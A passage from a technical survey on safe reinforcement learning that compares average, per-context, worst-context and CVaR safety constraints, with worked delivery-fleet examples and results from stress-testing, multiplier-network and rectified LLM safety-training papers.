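Later methods, known as *slice discovery*, usually take the model's errors into account when forming clusters. Domino, from 2022, groups images by their content and the type of error, then looks for a phrase that describes each group. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, start from a model that first predicts concepts that people understand, such as a bird's size, and then derives its answer from them. Their algorithm takes the validation images that the model got wrong and proceeds as follows:

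1. It changes each predicted concept in turn, measures how much the model's answer shifts, and keeps the concepts with the largest effect for each class.
2. It clusters the images by the model's confidence in those concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both the same true concepts and the same predicted ones.
3. It changes the concepts again to find those that most affect whether an image belongs to a cluster. These concepts become the cluster's description.

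One test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The known problem groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. For each problem group, Konforti and colleagues took the best-matching cluster and checked how many of its ten most typical images belonged to the group. In one version of the model, 83% did with their method, compared with 62% for Domino and 9% for k-means. Across all images in the matching clusters, the figures were 76%, 24% and 3%.

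The algorithm also found an interaction between apparent size and background that led the model to misclassify some landbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its errors. One cluster contained landbirds that the model had mistaken for medium-sized birds. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, as were nearly all of those with a lake behind them.

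The researchers got these results on problems whose answers they already knew. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that most slice discovery benchmarks involve classifying whole images, with simple misleading correlations in the data. Konforti and colleagues' method also needs concept labels, so it may miss a failure whose cause is not among the labeled concepts.

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, cluster X-rays by how much coarse and fine detail each contains, because hospital records may omit technical differences between images and a network may learn to discard those differences from its internal representation even when they affect its accuracy. Performance varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same sizes, in some cases nearly twice as much. It was often much worse on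 images with an unusual mix of coarse and fine detail, but in a few tests it was better, so an unusual mix is a reason to check performance rather than proof of a problem.

To compare clusters of failures, an operator also needs the number of episodes in each condition. Among the fleet's 100 failures per 100,000 episodes, a clustering method might find one group of 55 on rainy nights and another of 45 by day. If 2,000 of those episodes were on rainy nights and 90,000 were by day, the failure rate is 55 times as high on rainy nights.

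### Searching for failures in simulation

Clustering requires failures, and a reliable system may produce hardly any. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for them by training a second learning system to make the first one fail. Researchers had applied it to self-driving vehicles by 2018, but mostly with simple academic driving models. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried it on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway.

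They first chose to let the search disturb the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. A probability model specified how likely each error was, with larger errors becoming more likely at greater distances. At every time step, the stress tester chose an error and the truck's software reacted to the resulting position estimate. The tester's reward was the logarithm of the error's probability, so less probable errors reduced the reward more. If the episode ended without a collision, the tester also received a penalty that grew with the smallest distance between the truck and the nearest vehicle. Over repeated episodes, it learned to cause crashes with errors that were as probable as possible.

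Random simulation, which draws errors from the probability model, produced no collisions in 2,000 episodes. After 1,000 training episodes, the stress tester caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further episodes. That rate does not estimate how often the truck would crash in use, because the tester had learned to pick the errors that cause crashes.

The tester also tended to repeat one pattern. Warner and colleagues compared it with a method that repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous error sequences found so far. That method caused collisions in only 3.1% of 300 episodes, but they were more varied and more probable than the tester's. Four of its nine collisions were physically unavoidable given the truck's brakes, but the planning software could have prevented the other five. An engineer looking for unlisted conditions may learn more from those five than from hundreds of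 near-identical crashes.

These searches varied sensor errors during an episode, whereas a context stays the same throughout. Finding new contexts requires a search over starting conditions as well. *Dynasto* (2026) does this for driving by using reinforcement learning to control other traffic and an evolutionary search to vary the starting conditions. The engineer still has to establish whether a condition found this way occurs in real use, and how often. Warner and colleagues did not test whether their simulated failures would also occur on real roads.

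### Training without group labels

Some training methods try to protect rare groups without a group label for each example. Liu and colleagues train an ordinary model, then train a second model with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. On Waterbirds, the worst group made up 1.2% of the training images but 19% of the first model's mistakes. The second model's accuracy on that group was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 91.4% for a method that used group labels throughout.

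However, Liu and colleagues chose the training settings using a small validation set with group labels, so someone still had to know which groups to look at. When they chose the settings for average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group fell to 62.5%.

Newer work has weakened this dependence. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 89.3% on the same benchmark without using group labels for training or for choosing settings, close to the 90.9% of its standard version. The result depends on validation data that represent the conditions of use, and measuring it still required group labels in the test data. An operator can therefore train without naming the groups, or limit context-CVaR (the average over the worst share of contexts), but must still identify a particular group's members to show that the group is safe.

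The list of groups to watch can also go out of date. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) examines how reliably prediction methods meet a target in each of several groups. When each group had its own threshold, the group that most often came last did so in only 30–41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if all four groups came last equally often. Retraining a system may therefore move the problem to a group that previously looked safe.

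### Conditions known in time to act

A policy can adapt only to what it can observe before or during an episode. The fleet has the time of day, the route and the weather forecast before a trip begins. A chatbot's operator may learn that a user was in crisis only by reviewing the conversation later. The operator can still count failures among such users and respond by asking a question at the start or making the chatbot more careful with everyone. But a limit that applies only to users in crisis can't guide the chatbot's behaviour if the chatbot can't recognise them.

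Contexts should also be defined by things the system does not influence. Suppose the fleet had a separate stratum for trips with emergency braking. A more careful policy would avoid most of these emergencies and leave only the hardest ones, so the failure rate in that stratum could rise as the fleet became safer. Conversation topics pose a similar problem because a chatbot's answers can change the subject, so the topic of the user's first message is a safer choice.

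Many conditions fall in between, and the system has to infer them while it operates. The driving method in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* estimates the context from the first steps of an episode. It also predicts upcoming contexts from earlier episodes and calculates a region around each prediction that should contain the true context with probability at least 1 − α. The vehicle then takes only actions that appear safe throughout the region. If there are none, it uses a cautious fallback such as braking.

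In a simulated highway merge where the context had a 30% chance of changing between episodes, using one fixed constraint for all contexts led to collisions in 6.72% of episodes. Forecasting the context reduced this to 2.03%. The full method, which also uses a calibrated region to allow for forecast errors, reduced it to 0.21%.

The accompanying guarantee is much weaker than those results. It assumes that the region has the stated coverage, that each prediction of the distance to other vehicles is too optimistic with probability at most q, and that a safe action exists. The vehicle then keeps its safety margin for the next n steps with probability at least 1 − α − nq. With α = 0.05, q = 0.01 and n = 10, this lower bound is 85%. Over 100 steps, or ten 10-step periods, the bound on the probability of losing the margin is 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, which is above 1 and therefore guarantees nothing. Reducing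 that bound to 0.001 would require α + nq = 0.0001.

The coverage is also an average over episodes, so it can hide failures in a rare context, just as a cost budget can. With α = 0.05, the region could miss the true context on every rainy night and still meet its coverage target, because rainy nights make up only 2% of the fleet's episodes.

### When the system mistakes the context

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adjusts a vehicle's safety rules to the detected context. Under strong changes in traffic and sensor noise, the method averaged 1.55 violations, compared with 4.76 for fixed rules and 165.10 for no rules. It also earned about 8% less reward than fixed rules. However, the detector was given the true context by the simulator, so the experiment did not test detection errors. Tomashevskiy lists inaccurate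 context detection as a limitation and does not claim a strict guarantee when it occurs.

Suppose the operator forbids fast driving on rainy nights, and the fleet uses the leftover budget to drive fast on 69% of dry nights. If its detector mistakes one rainy night in ten for a dry one, the fleet drives fast on 6.9% of rainy nights, and its failure rate on rainy nights is 0.0021. That rate is more than twice the budget, but it raises the overall average by only 0.00004.

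If the operator also uses the detector to sort the results, these failures go into the dry-night column, and the report shows no failures on rainy nights. Wrong labels can do similar damage when training relies on them. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) tested a method that uses group labels to reduce bias. On one image dataset, measured bias rose from 15.73% with correct labels to 38.48% with 50% label noise. The operator can at least keep the detector's mistakes out of the measurements by taking each trip's weather from an independent source, such as a nearby weather station.

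## Setting a limit for each condition or for the worst one

An operator who counts rainy nights separately can also limit them separately. A *per-context constraint* gives every context z its own limit u(z) on the conditional cost:

E[C | z] ≤ u(z) for every context z.

A *worst-context constraint* puts one limit u, a common cap, on the highest conditional cost of any context:

max over z of E[C | z] ≤ u.

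A common cap is therefore a per-context constraint with equal limits. Neither formula contains the share p(z), so a context gets no extra allowance for being rare. On the fleet's rainy nights, the ceiling drops from d/p = 0.05 to the cap the operator chooses.

A cap at or below the average budget d makes that budget redundant, because an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. If the cap is higher than d, the operator needs both the cap and the budget.

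### The fleet under a common cap

Suppose the fleet keeps its average budget of 0.001 and adds a cap of 0.005. Fast driving fails with probability 0.03 on rainy nights and 0.01 on dry ones, so the cap allows it on one sixth of rainy nights and half of dry nights. Daytime driving fails at a rate of only 0.0005 at full speed, so the cap does not affect it. The average cost is

0.90 × 0.0005 + 0.08 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.00095,

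which is within the budget. The fleet can therefore use its whole allowance in every context, and it earns 0.90 + 0.08 × 1/2 + 0.10 × 1/6 = 0.9567 in extra reward per episode.

| Common cap | Failure rate by day | Dry nights | Rainy nights | Average | Extra reward | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0275 | 0.00100 | 0.9917 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0044 | 0.01 | 0.00100 | 0.9683 | 2.4% |
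| 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.00095 | 0.9567 | 3.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00055 | 0.9113 | 8.1% |

Giving up 3.5% of the extra reward lowers the worst failure rate from 0.0275 to 0.005. But total failures per 100,000 episodes fall only from 100 to 95, because rainy-night failures drop from 55 to 10 while dry-night failures rise from 0 to 40. A regulator who objects to one rainy-night trip in 36 failing would see a large improvement, while an insurer who pays the same sum for every failure would barely notice.

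Tightening the cap reduces reward much more below 0.0055 than above it. Above that level the average budget is still binding, so each failure avoided in the rain allows one more on a dry night, and the fleet loses only the difference between 167 and 100 units of reward. Below it, the cap slows the fleet on both rainy and dry nights, with no offsetting gain. Lowering the cap by 0.001 reduces reward by about 0.0013 above 0.0055 and 0.0113 below it. An operator with a simulator can plot reward against the cap before choosing a value.

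A tighter average budget could also bring the rainy-night rate down to 0.005, but less efficiently. The budget would have to fall to 0.00055, giving up 7.6% of the extra reward, and the operator could find that budget only by knowing every reward and failure probability in advance. An operator who relied only on the ceiling d/p would need a budget of 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001. The fleet could then drive fast on only 22% of day trips and never at night.

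Caps also limit the average better when the weather changes. In the wet season described earlier, with rainy nights at 10% of episodes, the original policy averages 0.00316. The policy with a cap of 0.005 averages 0.00131, which still exceeds the budget. With a cap of 0.001, the average stays within 0.001 under any mix of the three contexts.

### Choosing unequal caps

A single limit for every context is easy to state and check, but it can be too loose to be useful in one context and impossible to meet in another. A cap of 0.005 would let the fleet's daytime failure rate rise tenfold. That rise would exceed the average budget because days are so common, but the same deterioration in a rare context that is normally very safe would not.

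A sensible starting point for a context's cap is the lowest failure rate that any available policy achieves there. An engineer can estimate this rate by training a policy in that context on safety cost alone. The cap has to be above that rate, preferably with some room, because training and measurement are both noisy.

How far a condition's cap can sit above the average budget is a judgement about harm and who bears it. If failures in the rain injure people more severely, it is usually better to give those failures a higher cost, so that the average budget reflects their severity too. A higher cap is harder to justify when the contexts are kinds of user, because the same people then bear the extra risk every time, and more reward for the operator is a poor reason to impose it on them.

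Unequal caps guarantee the average budget if they satisfy Σ p(z) × u(z) ≤ d. For example, caps of 0.0005 by day, 0.004 on dry nights and 0.01 on rainy nights have a weighted average of 0.00097. The fleet then earns 0.9653, slightly more than under the common cap of 0.005. But these caps depend more heavily on rain staying rare. In the wet season, their weighted average would be 0.00173.

The operator should fix the caps before seeing the trained policy's results. Otherwise a developer can set each cap just above the rate the policy reached.

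### One multiplier for each context

To train under these limits, an algorithm can give each context its own multiplier. With the cap of 0.005 the average budget has slack, so its multiplier is zero and the problem becomes

max over policies, min over all μ(z) ≥ 0, of E[R] − Σ μ(z) × (E[C | z] − u(z)).

The penalty for one failure in context z is μ(z) / p(z), because each context contributes to the expected reward in proportion to its share, p(z). In the fleet's solution, this penalty is 0 by day, 100 on dry nights and 167 on rainy nights, whereas under the average budget it was 167 in every context.

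The multiplier in the rain is still 167, even though the failure rate has fallen by more than four fifths, because a fast rainy trip stops being worthwhile at that value under either rule. With a separate multiplier for rainy nights, the multiplier keeps rising until the rainy-night failure rate falls to 0.005, and good daytime results can no longer stop it early.

Rare conditions still provide little data when each condition has its own multiplier. A batch of 1,000 episodes still has about 20 rainy nights, with an expected 0.1 failures at the capped rate. About 90% of batches would contain no rainy-night failure, and the multiplier would fall after each of them. With per-condition limits, however, an engineer can safely schedule more rainy nights in the simulator, because a conditional cost does not depend on how often its context occurs. Oversampling changed the limit set by an average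 budget, but here it only improves the estimate of the cost being limited.

### A multiplier for every starting state

The fleet has three contexts, but a robot can start from infinitely many positions and speeds, and no table can hold a multiplier for each. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, introduced a neural network that takes a starting state and outputs its multiplier. Write V(s) for the expected reward from starting state s, V_C(s) for the expected cost and λ(s) for the multiplier. Training then looks for a balance in

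the average over starting states of −V(s) + λ(s) × (V_C(s) − d),

where the policy tries to make the expression small and the multiplier network tries to make it large. A second network estimates V_C(s). If the estimate is above the limit, training raises the multiplier for that state, and if it is below, training lowers it.

In some starting states, no policy can meet the safety limit. A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so if an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, no policy can avoid the crash. Ma and colleagues call such states infeasible and exclude them from the requirement. The algorithm isn't told in advance which states are infeasible, but the multiplier can help identify them, because training only pushes it up in a state where every policy exceeds the limit.

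Ma and colleagues therefore use the multipliers to judge whether a state is safe. A multiplier of zero means the state is comfortably safe, a moderate value means the limit is constraining the policy, and a very large value means no policy is safe there. In their experiments, they counted values above 2 as very large, a threshold they chose to suit the scale of the rewards and costs. In one episode, the multiplier rose above 2 as a simulated robot met moving blocks. The robot turned round and waited, and the multiplier dropped once the blocks had moved away.

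A large multiplier suggests that no policy can meet the safety limit in a condition, but it does not prove this. The multiplier also grows if training has failed to find a safe policy that exists, or if the cost network overestimates the danger. An operator should confirm the result before declaring the limit impossible to meet.

Theorem 9 in the paper needs a correction. According to Theorem 8, which is correct, if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the limit in each of them also meets it on average. The policies allowed under the stricter per-state rule are therefore a subset of those allowed under the average rule. According to Theorem 9, under certain convexity assumptions, the best reward under the stricter rule is *at least as high* as under the average rule. But the best policy in a subset can't earn more than the best policy in the whole set, so when all starting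 states are feasible, Theorem 9 can hold only with equality. In the fleet, applying the limit of 0.001 to each context reduces the extra reward by 8.1%.

The experiments fit that reading. In three tasks where simulated robots had to walk under a speed limit, the new method did earn more than algorithms with an average constraint, but this must reflect better training, since a stricter rule cannot create reward. In two harder navigation tasks it earned less and was much safer. The requirement was that at most 10% of a robot's actions be dangerous, and Ma and colleagues counted the test episodes, out of 100, that broke it:

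| Task | Method | Average share of dangerous actions | Episodes over the limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing buttons | Multiplier network | 6.4% | 3 | 17.1 |
| Pressing buttons | Three methods with an average constraint | 10.5–13.2% | 52–73 | 18.8–25.7 |
| Driving to a goal | Multiplier network | 6.1% | 8 | 7.5 |
| Driving to a goal | Three methods with an average constraint | 9.8–16.7% | 47–77 | 11.0–18.6 |

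The 9.8% entry is the most telling because that policy met the average limit in the goal task, yet 47 of its 100 test episodes exceeded the limit. Part of the multiplier network's advantage comes from a more conservative policy overall, which left more than a third of its allowance unused. Some of the variation between episodes is also due to chance rather than differences in starting states.

Ma and colleagues acknowledged that training tends to oscillate. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* explains why the oscillation is worse with a multiplier network than with a single multiplier. Multipliers always lag behind the policy, so they keep rising after it has become safe and keep falling after it has become dangerous. In a network, raising the output for one state also raises it for similar states, so an overshoot near a hazard spreads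 into safe areas. When the policy stops visiting a hazard, the network also gradually loses the penalty it had learned there.

The 2026 repair has two parts. A penalty that grows with the square of the violation acts at once, while the multiplier is still catching up. And the network no longer takes small steps in whatever direction raises the penalty. For each sampled state x, the algorithm calculates the value that the multiplier ought to have next,

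max(λ(x) + ρ × F(x), 0),

where F(x) is the estimated violation and ρ the strength of the squared penalty, and then trains the network to output that value. If violations remain too large, ρ rises by 1% at a time, up to a ceiling of 5.

On eight simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each, the repaired method had the best overall combination of reward and safety cost, and its results varied less than those of the other methods. The original kind of multiplier network swung widely on the same tasks. Keeping the squared penalty but returning to the old way of updating the network brought the swings back, so both parts seem to matter. The proof that the multipliers converge assumes that the networks can represent any function exactly and that the violation is a convex function of the policy, and neither assumption holds for real neural networks.

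None of this solves the problem of rare conditions. The algorithm updates the multipliers on random batches of 256 states from its past experience. If a context accounts for one state in a thousand, 77% of those batches contain no example of it. The multiplier for that context then depends on what the network has learned from other states. This sometimes works. In one navigation task, the multipliers looked physically sensible even at speeds the robot had rarely tried. A faster robot needs more distance to stop, and a network can extrapolate that pattern. The network has less relevant data to extrapolate from if the rare context differs in kind, as rain does for a fleet that has learned mostly in sunshine.

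### A limit on every response

In language model training, negative costs let very harmless responses offset harmful ones. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues proposed *rectified policy optimization*. It replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a safe response counts as zero however harmless it is, and requires the average of these rectified costs to be zero. Since rectified costs are never negative, their average is zero only if they are all zero, so this amounts to requiring every response to be safe.

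The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and fixed reward and cost models score each answer.
2. The algorithm separates the safe answers from the unsafe ones. Safe answers influence training only through their reward.
3. For unsafe answers, it subtracts λ times the cost objective from the reward objective and divides the result by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on a similar scale.
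4. It increases λ in proportion to the batch's average rectified cost. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, λ never falls.

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on the model mentioned earlier, which met the average limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, because it already met that constraint. In runs with the average constraint, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe at the end of training, compared with only a few responses when the team used rectified costs.

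They then compared finished models. Safe RLHF and SACPO, a method that trains directly on preference data, both use the average constraint. The team used its cost model to judge answers to one set of test prompts and GPT-4o to judge answers to another.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
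| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

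With Safe RLHF, the smaller model's average cost was −6.92, well below a limit of zero, but 23% of its responses were unsafe. Rectification reduced that to under 9% and made the model slightly more helpful. The GPT-4o column is more independent evidence than the cost model's judgments, because the cost model also supplied the training signal. In that column, rectified training has the same safety ranking but much lower safety levels. Much of the gap may come from the prompts, since most of those used in the GPT-4o evaluation were designed to invite harm.

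A limit on every response is stricter than a limit on each prompt. Suppose a model answers a prompt with a cost of −10 nine times out of ten and a cost of 5 the tenth time. The expected cost is −8.5, which satisfies a per-context constraint, but it violates the rectified constraint because one answer in ten is unsafe. For the delivery fleet, the equivalent rule would be that no trip may ever fail. The fleet could comply only by always driving slowly, which would eliminate its extra reward.

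Language models can rarely meet such a rule exactly. A model that samples its words gives almost every possible answer some small probability, including the unsafe ones. The average rectified cost then stays above zero and λ keeps growing, so Peng and colleagues capped it, at 15 for the larger model and 80 for the smaller one. With λ held at a finite value, training maximises

the average over prompts and responses of R − λ × max(C, 0), less a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

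This is again an average. Ignoring the drift penalty, an unsafe answer is worth giving whenever its extra reward exceeds λ times its cost, just as speeding in the rain was worthwhile when the price was below 167.

Rectification therefore only stops negative costs from offsetting positive ones. The fleet's costs are 0 or 1, so max(C, 0) equals C and the method would change nothing on its rainy nights. If a language model's average rectified cost is e, a type of prompt that makes up a share p of all prompts can still have an average rectified cost of up to e/p.

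It also matters whether the max is applied before or after averaging. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) apply it after, penalising max(E[C] − d, 0). If rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, a fixed penalty weight of that maximum divided by ε keeps the average cost at most ε over the budget, and training has no multiplier to adjust. But low costs on some prompts can still offset high costs on others, because the averaging comes first. The researchers chose this deliberately, arguing that a limit on every sample makes training focus on the single worst violation and become brittle.

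### Offsetting over time and over contexts

The question of what to average before checking the limit also arises when a system learns in use. Pandit and colleagues' method for choosing between controllers drops the running total that lets low-cost rounds offset high-cost ones. In each round, it uses the current estimates of every controller's cost to find the smallest penalty that brings the expected cost down to the budget. If the expected cost is already low enough, it applies no penalty.

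They tested it on two simulated problems over 20,000 episodes. In one, a supervisor chose among six controllers for a small drone after seeing its starting state and payload, and the drone was allowed to overshoot its target height by 1.75 centimetres on average. In the other, the supervisor chose a thermostat schedule from the weather forecast, with a daily limit on discomfort. The total excess over budget, counting only the episodes that exceeded it, was 6 to 9 times lower than with two standard methods. The drone also came closer to the best performance possible within the budget, with an accumulated shortfall of 57, compared with 88 and 94 for the standard methods.

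Much of the difference arose early in training, because the standard methods start with no penalty and must exceed the budget before they learn to stay within it. On the drone, they took about 10,000 episodes to settle, compared with under 1,000 for the new method.

In these experiments, however, the budget still applied to an average over contexts, so the 6-to-9-fold improvement is evidence about offsetting over time only.

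Pandit and colleagues also give a per-context version, which they analyse but do not test. The algorithm calculates the expected cost for the current context instead of averaging over all contexts. Even if an adversary chooses the contexts, the algorithm guarantees that the total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the violation per round shrinks towards zero.

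That guarantee is weak for a rare context. Suppose the fleet makes 100,000 trips under a cap of 0.005 and drives fast on all 2,000 rainy nights. Each of those trips exceeds the cap by 0.025, which adds up to 50. With two actions and every other factor in the bound set to one, which is generous, the bound is about 450. The guarantee could not rule out this behaviour until the fleet had made about 8 million trips. An operator who needs assurance about rainy nights has to examine those nights directly.

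The method also needs a ceiling on its penalty, and a ceiling that is too low can keep it from meeting the budget. In the building experiment, the penalty needed to meet the budget was 0.31. With a ceiling of 0.1, discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day for the whole run, against a limit of 10. Tighter limits need higher penalties. For the drone, the necessary penalty rose from 0.11 to 6.04 as the permitted overshoot fell from 2 centimetres to half a centimetre. The cap on λ in rectified training can also be too low.

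### Limits for each task in meta-learning

In *meta-learning*, a system trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. For example, a robot might have to cope with floors of different friction. Each task serves as a context, except that the system may have to work out from experience which task it faces.

Researchers in safe meta-reinforcement learning have moved from average limits towards limits for each task. Khattar and colleagues (2023), in *A CMDP-Within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the violation averaged over tasks, so a few tasks can have large violations even when the average is low. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, require the system to meet its constraints at every step of adapting to a task. To find a policy that is safe in all training tasks, they improve it at each step on the task where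 it currently violates the limit most, which is a direct way to train under a worst-context constraint.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, extend the idea to tasks the system does not recognise at first. In simulation, their algorithm collects a set of representative tasks and learns a good policy for each, plus one cautious policy that is safe in all of them. In the real task, it starts with the cautious policy. It then uses the most promising of the other policies in a small fraction of episodes, and raises that fraction as long as the measured rewards and costs match the predictions from simulation. If they stop matching, it discards that policy and tries the next.

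The mixture always meets the limit for the task, but only on average over episodes. A candidate policy may exceed the limit whenever it runs, and the cautious policy's slack offsets the excess. The same is true of the fleet's solution under a cap, where a rainy-night rate of 0.005 means that one trip in six has a failure probability of 0.03 and the other five carry no risk.

The guarantee also may not cover rare tasks. It holds with probability at least 1 − 26δ, minus a further term, where δ is also the share of tasks that the representative set may miss. If δ is 0.02 or more, the set could miss a condition as rare as the fleet's rainy nights. Getting the total failure probability below 0.02 would require a δ under 0.00077, and the algorithm would then start by sampling nearly 90 million simulated tasks. Adding known rare conditions to the set by hand takes far less computation, and random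 sampling can then be kept for conditions that nobody has listed.

Averaging can also return when a system is uncertain which task it faces. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) train a system to estimate the probability that it will stay safe indefinitely, given its current belief about the task. That probability is an average over the possible tasks, weighted by that belief. A delivery vehicle with no information yet about light or weather would estimate a 0.00185 probability of failure on a fast trip, below a cap of 0.005, although the true probability in the rain is 0.03. The estimate improves as evidence arrives, but a vehicle that is already going too fast may not have time to use the better estimate. When the stakes are high, it is safer to apply the limit to each task that the evidence has not ruled out.

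### When no policy is safe in some context

Most of these methods assume that the limits are achievable. The per-context version of the controller-selection method needs a policy that stays below the limit by some margin in every context. In control engineering, this policy is usually a known fallback controller. Ni and Kamgarpour's method needs a single policy that stays below the limit by some margin in every task. The number of real-world trials it requires grows at least with the inverse square of that margin, so halving the margin at least quadruples the number of trials.

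Suppose that even slow driving failed on 2% of the fleet's rainy nights, so no policy could meet a cap of 0.005 in those conditions. With one multiplier per context, the rainy-night multiplier would grow without limit, and the fleet would drive as safely in the rain as it could. Driving in other conditions need not get worse, provided the policy handles each context separately. A method that always works on the worst violation would do less well. Rainy nights would exceed the cap by at least 0.015, while dry nights could exceed it by at most 0.005, so every update would target rainy nights even if dry nights also exceeded the cap.

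The operator should first check whether the limit can be met, using the same cost-only policy that was used to choose the caps. If that policy achieves 0.005 on rainy nights, the problem lies in the training, perhaps in too few rainy episodes or a poor cost predictor. If it can't get below 0.02, the present vehicles probably can't do much better.

Exempting rainy nights from a limit would then be a mistake. Slow driving already fails at a rate of 0.02 on those nights, so driving fast adds only 0.01 to the failure rate and still earns 5 more units of reward, or 500 per additional failure. Under the average budget alone, the fleet would drive fast on three quarters of rainy nights and again fail at a rate of 0.0275. A limit of 0.02 for rainy nights prevents this, while the limit for the other contexts stays at 0.005.

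The unavoidable failures should stay in the average. They use 0.0004 of the budget, daytime driving uses 0.00045, and the remaining 0.00015 lets the fleet drive fast on 19% of dry nights. But an operator who approves this arrangement accepts a rainy-night failure rate 20 times the average budget. If that is too high, the operator can improve the vehicles (for example, with better brakes or sensors), hand rainy trips to human drivers, or stop operating on rainy nights.

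## Limiting the tail of the cost distribution

A per-context cap protects rainy nights only if someone has listed them as a context and set a limit for them. A tail-risk limit requires less of the operator, who picks a share α, such as 2%, and limits the average cost over the worst 2%. How much this helps depends on whether that 2% consists of the worst single episodes or the worst contexts. If each episode's cost is either 0 or 1, a limit on the worst episodes is equivalent to a rescaled limit on the average cost over all episodes.

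### Value at risk and CVaR

Both of the usual tail measures are familiar from finance. The *value at risk* of an episode's cost C is the smallest level that the cost exceeds in at most a share α of episodes:

VaR_α(C) = the smallest η for which P(C > η) ≤ α.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst share α. It has a convenient formula, in which the value at risk is a minimising η:

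CVaR_α(C) = min over η of [ η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α ].

Suppose that of 100 episodes, 90 cost nothing, six cost 10 and four cost 50. The mean is 2.6. At α = 0.05 the value at risk is 10, because only 4% of episodes cost more than that. The worst five episodes are the four at 50 and one at 10, so the CVaR is (4 × 50 + 10) / 5 = 42. If the four worst episodes had cost 500 each, the value at risk would still be 10, while the CVaR would rise to 402.

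With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible cost. Lowering α therefore moves a CVaR limit from an average budget towards a limit on every episode.

### Worst episodes and worst contexts

*Episode-CVaR* ranks single episodes by their cost. If a share m of episodes fails and the cost is 0 or 1, the worst share α contains all the failures, as long as m is no larger than α, and successes fill the rest. If m is larger than α, it contains nothing but failures. Hence

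episode-CVaR = min(1, m/α).

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves this for classifiers and calls the result pessimistic, because the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR. In the delivery fleet, every policy with a mean of 0.001 has an episode-CVaR of 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05 at α = 0.02, wherever its failures occur.

Value at risk is even less informative here. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) points out that the quantiles of a 0/1 loss are always 0 or 1. The fleet's value at risk is 0 for any α of 0.001 or more. More flexible measures have the same problem. *SteinGate* limits the expected value of a smooth function h of the episode's total cost, but with 0/1 costs that value is h(0) + m × (h(1) − h(0)), which again depends only on m.

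*Context-CVaR* ranks contexts instead. It averages the cost within each context and then takes the tail of those averages, so the formula above applies with the conditional cost E[C | z] in place of C.

| Policy | Average | Episode-CVaR, α = 0.02 | Context-CVaR, α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained under the average budget | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0275 |
| Same failure rate in every context | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
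| Trained with a cap of 0.005 | 0.00095 | 0.0475 | 0.005 |

Episode-CVaR is never below context-CVaR at the same α. Both average the cost over a share α of episodes, but the episodes are selected by their outcomes for episode-CVaR and only by their context for context-CVaR. The two would be equal in the fleet if all the failures happened on rainy nights, at a rate of 0.05, which is also the ceiling d/p for a context with a 2% share.

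A strict enough limit on episode-CVaR would therefore protect rainy nights, but it would greatly reduce the fleet's extra reward. Limiting episode-CVaR to 0.005 at α = 0.02 is the same as the average budget of 0.0001 considered earlier, which leaves an extra reward of only 0.20, compared with 0.9567 under a context-CVaR limit of 0.005.

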